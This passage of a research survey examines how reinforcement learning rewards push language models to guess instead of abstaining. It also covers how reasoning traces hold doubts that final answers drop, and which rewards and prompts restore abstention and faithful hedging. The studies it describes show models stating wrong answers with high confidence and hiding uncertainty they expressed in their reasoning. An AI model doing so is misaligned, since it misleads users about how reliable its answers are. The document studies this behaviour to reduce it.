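If all four guesses in a group are wrong, every reward is 0, so the group doesn't change the model or move it back toward abstention. When each guess has a 5% chance of being correct, this happens in about 81% of such groups.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average size of this push for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let n be the number of replies per question, h the chance that the model answers instead of abstaining, and p the chance that its answer is right. When only correct answers earn a reward, their formula becomes

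average push toward answering = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × p.

With n = 8, h = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the push is 0.0875. It weakens as abstentions become rare, because few groups then contain both answers and abstentions. If each update raised the log-odds of answering by the current value of the push, abstentions on this question would fall from 50% to 10% of replies in about 40 updates and to 1% in about 310. If developers later introduced a reward for abstaining, it would at first have few abstentions to reinforce.

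The push is also proportional to p, so abstentions disappear fastest on questions that the model usually gets right, where they are least useful. On a question with no correct answer, p is 0 and there is no direct push. Abstention can still become rarer on such questions, because the model uses the same weights for every question and an update on one can change its reply to another.

Training on a question whose answer the model doesn't know directly favors guessing. Ordinary RLVR data leave out questions that have no answer, because an automatic check would have nothing to compare the reply with. If the model abstains less on unanswerable questions after training, that change has to have spread from the answerable ones. Most experiments on reasoning and abstention use unanswerable questions, so they measure this indirect effect.

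This kind of reward also does little to correct a model that is consistently wrong. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so no update moves it away from that answer. Similarly, no update would move a model that always abstained away from abstaining.

If training gives a reward of b for an abstention and r for a correct answer, answering has the higher expected reward when p × r is greater than b, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model whose answers were right about 70% of the time before training. The rule predicts that this model will keep answering if an abstention earns less than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. The model did not end up abstaining on nearly everything in any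 of their runs below that level. If a model's initial accuracy is too low to favor answering, it can still avoid this outcome by improving quickly enough during training.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, some answerable and some not, and covers six situations in which a model should abstain.

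| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale information | What is the current audience score of a show's latest season? |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Missing context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? |
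| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

Kirichenko and colleagues took most of the datasets from earlier work, but made three themselves by removing the background from questions in the mathematics and science tests GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA. One of the resulting questions reads only "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of places in a cell as options. A reasoning model called s1.1 chose "ribosome to the proteasome".

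A small Llama model judges whether each reply is an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample of replies from two models. Its instructions define abstention broadly, to include hedges, requests for clarification, corrections of a false premise and replies that present several viewpoints. The judge is also given a label indicating whether the tested model should have abstained. The instructions say this label may be unreliable, but it could still bias the judge toward that label in doubtful cases.

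The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It varied from near zero on medical questions that lacked the patient's details to almost 100% on a set of questions about unknowable facts. Larger models were hardly better, with Llama 3.1 Instruct averaging 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. On most datasets, models rarely abstained unnecessarily.

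### The stages of Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The table shows accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
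| DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention. Abstention drops at both model sizes, but only by 2 points and 1 point, far less than it gains from DPO. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used mathematics and instructions that a program can check, so any effect on the benchmark's other topics must have carried over from training on those tasks.

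The increase after DPO seems to conflict with the evidence that preference tuning discourages hedges. The benchmark's broad definition of abstention may explain this, since human raters could dislike "I think" and still like a reply that corrects a false premise. Tülu 3's post-training data also included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which probably inflated its scores.

Questions with missing context were an exception to the overall improvement. The 8B model's abstention on these questions dropped sharply during supervised tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

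### Reasoning models and their instruct versions

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop when comparing two reasoning models with the instruct models they were built from. The table also includes OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, but these may differ in more than their reasoning training.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
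| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Abstention fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. The average drop was 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original level, though Kirichenko and colleagues report it as 24%. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest.

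Neither reasoning model went through reinforcement learning itself, although this result is often taken as evidence about it. Their developers trained them with supervised learning on traces generated by other reasoning models. If nearly all those traces end in a definite answer, imitation alone could teach a model to end with one, just as Kang and colleagues' trivia model never learned to abstain when its training examples always gave an answer. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for o1, which abstained only 3 points less often than GPT-4o.

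Longer reasoning did not improve abstention either. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1's reasoning traces after 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. As the limit rose, its accuracy on answerable questions improved. For unanswerable questions, its abstention stayed about the same on GSM8K and got worse on another set of mathematics problems. The traces often contain a remark that something is missing, but the model answers anyway.

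Raising o1's reasoning effort, which users can set to low, medium or high, did not consistently change how often it abstained. On the GPQA questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the other two sets, the setting changed the rate by no more than 3 points. OpenAI does not disclose what the setting does, so these figures don't show whether longer reasoning caused the differences.

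### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides a more direct test. It compares four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems.

To make unanswerable problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary ones in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary fact
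- making a fact ambiguous
- adding an impossible condition
- asking about something the problem never mentions
- removing the question itself.

Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's problems to be properly unanswerable. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o was 67%.

In one example, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers begin with 1, so the erased number is 7. When that fact was removed, a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Both 37 and 7 fit the altered problem, which gives no reason to prefer either.

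Abstention fell in every model tested after standard reinforcement learning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The largest relative drops exceeded 80%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only abstaining earned the reward. The table compares the results of the two kinds of training. SelfAware contains unanswerable questions about facts, such as where all aliens are located, while the questions in GSM8K are answerable.

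| Model | UMWP abstention, standard | UMWP abstention, with 10% | SelfAware abstention, standard | SelfAware abstention, with 10% | GSM8K accuracy, standard | GSM8K accuracy, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

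The three larger models learned to abstain far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, at which point its average rose to about 90%. It had rarely abstained before training, so it may have produced too few abstentions for the reward to reinforce.

The larger models lost up to 5 points of accuracy on GSM8K, and all three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The losses were larger when the data included more unanswerable problems. When these made up half of the data, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

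Shi and colleagues' SelfAware experiment included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to abstain on everything outside mathematics would have done just as well. They interpret the results as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining on an answerable problem, however difficult. It taught models to notice when a problem has no answer, but still favored guessing when a problem was merely too hard.

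A reply counted as an abstention only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box, as the prompt requested. A model that explained in other words that a fact was missing received no credit, so part of the measured change may be in how well models followed this instruction.

### A reward for stopping early

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with seven newer open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions from AbstentionBench and grade-school mathematics problems with one number removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

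All seven reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The instruct versions of the same models showed the opposite pattern overall, though this result came from only four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. The pairs come from several developers, so the finding is not limited to one model family, but the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

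The study also recruited people to answer 24 of the questions. The 83 who passed an attention check abstained more reliably than any of the models and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' traces tended to be longer when a question had no answer, even though the first quarter of the trace typically mentioned what was missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, to discourage this extra reasoning:

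reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 if the final reply is right (a correct answer, or an abstention where one is due) and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A second model finds that sentence. Suppose a trace first identifies missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and ends in a correct abstention. The reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If the trace ends at sentence 12 instead, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by identifying the missing information later, but the trained models mostly wrote shorter traces.

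They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mixture of 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, using SURE and two simpler rewards. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Reward | Trace length, unanswerable | Trace length, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens | – |
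| Correctness only | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens | −2 points |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 243 tokens | 275 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | 689 tokens | −3 points |

All three rewards increased abstention on unanswerable questions, by an average of about 15% with SURE. The result for correctness alone is the most informative about the cause, because the same kind of reward reduces abstention in ordinary training, but here an abstention could be the correct reply. SURE's main advantage was shortening the traces without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty caused.

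Together with Shi and colleagues' results, this suggests that reinforcement learning reduces abstention because of the training data and rewards developers choose, not anything inherent in the method. It is less clear how well the remedy works in other subjects. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured abstention on new questions from the same benchmarks used for training, and Shi and colleagues' one test outside mathematics had no answerable questions.

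### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

A model that abstains less should give more wrong answers, unless reasoning makes enough of its extra attempts correct. In 2025 the evidence seemed contradictory. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA after reasoning training, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, proposed that the training sequence explains the difference. They compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning versions, and grouped the reasoning models by whether developers had used supervised training on traces, reinforcement learning or both. The table shows the range of changes in the percentage of correct answers.

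| Training for reasoning | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy, so a model that replaced wrong answers with abstentions would score no better, and one that replaced correct answers with abstentions would appear to hallucinate more. They also counted as hallucinations some replies in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of space and never answered.

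The groups also differ in their comparison models. In three of the four pairs with the full sequence, the comparison model had already had post-training or was the same model with its reasoning switched off. The other two groups were mostly compared with base models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models without controlling the training data or other settings.

Li and Ng used different tests and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. TruthfulQA, which focuses on common misconceptions, and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA measure how often a model's answers are truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses the correct answer from two candidates. This table combines the results of both studies, and higher scores are better throughout.

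| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5 | 79.0 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | – | – | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1, which had the full sequence of training, did worse than V3 on all three of Li and Ng's tests but better on both of Yao and colleagues' tests. Both studies compared the same two models, so the order of the training stages cannot explain the opposite results. Li and Ng also found an exception to their own conclusion: o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test.

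One possible explanation is that R1 abstains less often than V3. V3 either abstained or answered wrongly on 76.2% of SimpleQA questions, and R1 on 71.5%. Suppose V3 abstained on 20% of the questions and R1 on only 5% (neither study gives the real figures). V3 would then have answered 56.2% wrongly and R1 66.5%, so R1 would have given both more correct answers and more wrong ones. The same change would lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, which counts a non-answer as truthful.

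R1's score on HaluEval-QA fell by almost 19 points. Willingness to answer can't explain the drop, because an abstention earns no points on that benchmark. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help a model recall a name but sometimes mislead it when it compares two plausible answers. Because the sample included only questions where V3 had done better, it can't show how often reasoning corrected a mistake.

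Some of the largest drops may have little to do with factual knowledge. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA should score about 50%, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 11.6%, possibly because many of its replies contained no usable choice.

Surveys of this literature differ in how much they conclude from it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, and states that reinforcement learning systematically reduces abstention. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, are more cautious. They examined 58 sources for a comparison in which a single change, with all else equal, improved reasoning and made a model less reliable on facts, but found none. The trade-off may still exist, but none of the sources they reviewed had isolated it.

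Yu and colleagues attribute many of the apparent disagreements to four differences between studies: how detailed the replies are, how readily the models answer, what evidence the grader can check, and which models and training methods the researchers compare. They think the claim that rewards favor answering has better support, from both theory and some experiments. They still want an experiment that trains copies of one model with different rewards, keeps the data and computing budget the same, and counts wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

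Such an experiment would be especially useful for answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The best evidence of reduced abstention comes from unanswerable questions, and the SimpleQA and TriviaQA studies in this dispute did not count abstentions. Results from unanswerable questions may not carry over, because a model could learn to notice that a word problem is missing a number and still invent the name of someone's spouse when it doesn't know it.

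None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The most recent proprietary models Kirichenko and colleagues tested were o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. These results may not carry over to models whose developers deliberately reward abstention. A model can still abstain often after reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini did on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

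## Uncertainty in the reasoning trace and in the final answer

A model can express doubts in its reasoning and then leave them out of its answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A SimpleQA question asks in which month and year the Pakistani minister Khusro Bakhtiar announced that the government was considering a business council with China. In its reasoning, Claude concluded that the announcement probably came in the first half of 2019, but it answered March 2019. The correct answer is June 2019, which is within the range Claude gave in its reasoning.

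Nothing in the reasoning pointed to March. When the researchers had a fresh session of Claude review the reasoning, apparently without its last line, the review criticized it for lacking a specific month. Claude had to choose a month because the question called for one and the prompt required a short, specific fact. The prompt also required a confidence score, and Claude gave 40%, so the reader saw some of the doubt. Without that requirement, the reply might have been just "March 2019".

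Training does little to make a model repeat doubts from its reasoning trace in its final answer. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so a model gets no reward for expressing doubt there, and a grader that ignores hedges, like SimpleQA's, doesn't reward it either. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) found that models often noted missing information in the trace but still gave a definite answer.

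### Unanswerable questions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether models detect that a question has no answer even when they go on to answer it. They gave five open reasoning models the unanswerable competition problems created for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Some traces ended in an invented answer, but in many others the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

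The researchers interrupted these failed traces at various points and made the models answer at once. This could produce a correct abstention in more than half of the endless traces and in a smaller but notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models could also usually explain what was wrong with it, but this is weaker evidence because the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

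Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% for most models by the end. They also worked on a different set of word problems, so they had learned more than the quirks of the first set. However, they may partly have detected explicit statements in the trace, such as a remark that a number was missing.

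When interrupted, the models produced "I don't know" less often, and with less confidence, in failed traces than in traces that ended in an abstention. The models seem to have detected the problem in many of the failed cases, but more weakly, so it is too strong to say that they made these errors knowingly.

To strengthen the signal, the researchers ran the classifier while the model reasoned. When the classifier indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning that information might be missing, told the model not to make assumptions and let it stop early. The table shows the results before and after this change.

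| Model | Abstained | Gave a definite answer | Never finished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17% → 61% | 28% → 16% | 55% → 23% | 62% → 61% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21% → 74% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 11% | 70% → 67% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37% → 74% | 25% → 16% | 38% → 10% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% → 75% | 17% → 12% | 36% → 12% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 78% | 18% → 10% | 28% → 12% | 67% → 65% |

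Most of the new abstentions replaced traces that had never finished, and definite answers fell by only 4 to 12 percentage points. The warning was essential, because without it, the chance to stop early increased definite answers in all five models. For R1 Distill Qwen 7B, they rose from 25% to 35%. A model that has to stop before it has resolved a doubt may guess.

### Measuring faithful hedges

For questions that do have an answer, a model can keep uncertainty in its final answer by hedging. The wording is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches how consistently the model gives that answer. For example, "It was 1912" is faithful if the model answers 1912 in nearly every attempt, but "possibly 1912" is more faithful if it does so in only half of them.

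Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this in 16 models. A judge model splits a reply into claims and rates how decisive the wording of each one is, from 0 to 1. The tested model then answers the question 20 more times. For each claim, a new reply counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither, and the average is the model's confidence. For a reply with N claims,

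faithfulness = 1 − (sum of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims) / N.

One of their examples is the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose all 20 new replies support the first claim, which the judge rates as fully decisive. For the birth year, 12 replies support 1961, 6 contradict it and 2 don't mention it, so the model's confidence is (12 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.65. If the judge gives "possibly" a decisiveness of 0.5, the score is

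1 − (0 + 0.15)/2 = 0.925.

Without "possibly", the second gap would be 0.35 and the score 0.825.

The faithfulness calculation does not use the correct birth year, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time is faithful if it states that year without a hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

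Liu, Yona and colleagues score a model on a whole dataset by averaging its faithfulness within each of ten confidence bands and weighting the bands equally. Without equal weighting, a model with high confidence in nearly every answer could score well by never hedging. When each reply makes a single claim, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. A model that gives every answer the same medium-strength hedge, regardless of its confidence, scores higher, at about 0.75, because the confidence its wording expresses differs from its actual confidence by only 0.25 on average.

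When the 16 models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores across ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often sounded certain when their answers varied widely. With the best simple request for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The stage of post-training made little difference in Tülu 3 8B. Its scores after supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 without a request, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with the best one.

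Liu, Yona and colleagues obtained larger gains with prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, for these prompts and for a version without the self-awareness description. The ranges cover results from prompts written by two models.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full prompt |
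|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging examples alone account for at least half of the gain in every model. Human judges preferred replies written under the full prompt to those under the simple request 83% of the time. However, no score in the table exceeds the 0.75 that uniform hedging could achieve, so the scores don't show whether the models hedged the right answers.

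### Whether different hedges mean different things

A model could use hedges consistently but differently from people, for example by writing "perhaps" only when it is fairly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for this by defining each hedge according to how the model itself used it. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by repeated sampling, over the sentences where the phrase appeared. They did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

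Different phrases carried similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation between phrases was typically 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a mean of 0.80, those standard deviations would be about 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Gemini. The meaning of a phrase also changed between datasets, so a reader who learned what a model's "probably" meant in one subject could not assume it meant the same in another.

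Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges can therefore be more informative than which words it uses to hedge.

They also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and the phrases became harder to tell apart in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This is consistent with the prompt making models hedge more often but not more selectively, though it doesn't prove that this change in hedging caused the higher faithfulness scores.

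Developers can also choose the phrases themselves. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a tuning method that assigns phrases to levels of confidence according to how people interpret the phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* presents a system that rewrites a finished answer to match a separate confidence estimate, which worked better than prompting. Its hedges can only be as good as that estimate, and the most robust estimates came from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute.

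### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Confidence scores avoid the ambiguity of words, but studies disagree about whether reasoning makes the scores more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They answered two sets of trivia questions and four sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and each set had 1,000 questions.

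In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for three model pairs on the trivia sets. NonambigQA consists of unambiguous questions from Google searches.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA gap | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 72% | 0.13 | 52% | 0.30 |
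| R1 Distill Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 73% | 0.04 | 49% | 0.20 |
| GLM-4 32B | 81% | 0.08 | 64% | 0.25 |
| GLM-Z1 32B (reasoning) | 82% | 0.03 | 57% | 0.21 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 72% | 0.13 | 51% | 0.30 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B (reasoning) | 69% | 0.10 | 45% | 0.29 |

All three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA but still better calibrated, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The count of 33 is uncertain because the published results for two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on all six datasets, which is probably a copying error.

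Mei and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on SimpleQA and four sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. The models often gave wrong answers with more than 85% confidence. They appeared well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they all got over 90% right, and badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they all got less than 40% right.

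The choice of tasks explains much of this difference. If a model always states 90% confidence, its confidence differs from its accuracy by 5 points when it gets 95% of answers right and by 55 points when it gets 35% right. Yoon and colleagues' models also had larger gaps on NonambigQA than on TriviaQA. Mei and colleagues also tested only reasoning models, so their results show that these models are overconfident on hard questions but not that reasoning caused the overconfidence. Testing Yoon and colleagues' model pairs on SimpleQA would show whether reasoning still has an advantage there.

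The studies differ more directly on the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues cut traces off at each tenth of their length and found that reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as more of the trace was kept. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini. On the GPQA science questions, high effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

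These findings are compatible if reasoning helps at first and then stops adding information. When Yoon and colleagues forced traces to continue past their normal end, calibration did not reliably improve. The result for questions that were always answered incorrectly needs careful interpretation, because any increase in confidence on them counts as worse calibration, even if confidence in correct answers rose just as much.

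Reviewing a trace improved some models' calibration. Mei and colleagues gave the trace to a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A neutral request made average calibration slightly worse, but asking the model to find flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns had commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, when the correct year was 1969. On review, the model identified the answer as a guess from biographical details and lowered its confidence to 20%.

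Only o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 benefited, while Claude became more overconfident after reviewing its traces. Even R1 could miss a serious error. On the Bakhtiar question, it answered December 2018 with 95% confidence and cited official records that supposedly confirmed the date. Searching for flaws revealed the lack of specific sources but lowered R1's confidence only to 90%.

### "Wait" and "maybe"

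Words of doubt in a trace are weak evidence that the model is wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards traces that reach correct answers, so if checking and reconsidering help, the phrases that introduce these steps become more common, including on questions where the first answer was right. A model trained on another model's traces can also learn these phrases by imitation. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1 Distill Qwen considered Pericles as an alternative and checked whether it was mixing up details, but its answer at every point in the trace was Cleisthenes, which is correct.

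If a word appears in nearly every trace, readers learn little about a particular trace from seeing it there. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and writes "maybe" in 90% of the traces that lead to a correct answer and 95% of those that lead to a wrong one. Seeing "maybe" then lowers the chance that the answer is correct only from 70% to about 69%.

Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of these words by having GPT-4.1 remove them from R1 Distill Qwen's traces while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The model became more overconfident, and its calibration gap on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.11. But its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose from 78% to 84%. The words had lowered the model's confidence in general without helping it distinguish its right answers from its wrong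 ones.

Removing the alternatives and changes of direction did more damage, raising the calibration gap to 0.16 and lowering the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one to 73%. This suggests that whether the model found a serious rival answer is a better sign of doubt than how often it wrote "wait". The evidence comes from one model, and a direct test would compare how often words like "wait" appear before right and wrong answers.

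### Missing hedges and blanket hedges

When an answer omits the model's doubt, the user has less help deciding what to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 have a 95% chance of being right and 20 have a 30% chance. About 18 will be wrong. If the model hedges only the 20 doubtful answers, a user who checks those will find about 14 of the errors. If it hedges none or all of them, a user who checks 20 answers at random will find about 4.

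Yona and colleagues object to hedging every answer for the same reason. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

One argument for selective hedging over abstention is that abstention also removes correct answers. In a simulation, a quarter of a model's answers are wrong, and the model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one 71% of the time, which is within the range found in earlier studies. To reduce the share of wrong answers to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, it could still offer those answers as possibilities. The benefit depends on users treating hedged answers as something to check, and the simulation does not test how people respond.

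Users may also prefer decisive answers and find constant qualifications tiresome. Yona and colleagues respond that a hedge can apply to a single date or line of code without qualifying the rest of the answer. On the Bakhtiar question, for example, Claude could have answered "the first half of 2019, possibly March", and the user would have known to check the month.

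## Training models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong

The usual reward for training reasoning models gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so a developer who wants fewer wrong answers can start by scoring the two differently.

### Separate rewards for abstentions and wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reward a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They train with GRPO, which scores each reply by comparing its reward with its group's average. Suppose a group contains four abstentions, one correct guess and three wrong ones. The average reward is (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. Each abstention scores 0.25 above the average, so the four abstentions add up to +1. The correct guess scores 1.25 above it and each wrong guess 0.75 below it, so the four guesses add up to −1. The update therefore makes abstention more likely, whereas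 rewarding only correct answers would make guessing more likely for the same group.

If an abstention earns a, the guessing threshold is (1 + a)/2, which is 50% when a = 0.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web documents. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without the documents. "Correctness only" scores an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer.

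| Reward | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only | Yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way | Yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Before training | No | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Correctness only | No | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Three-way | No | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

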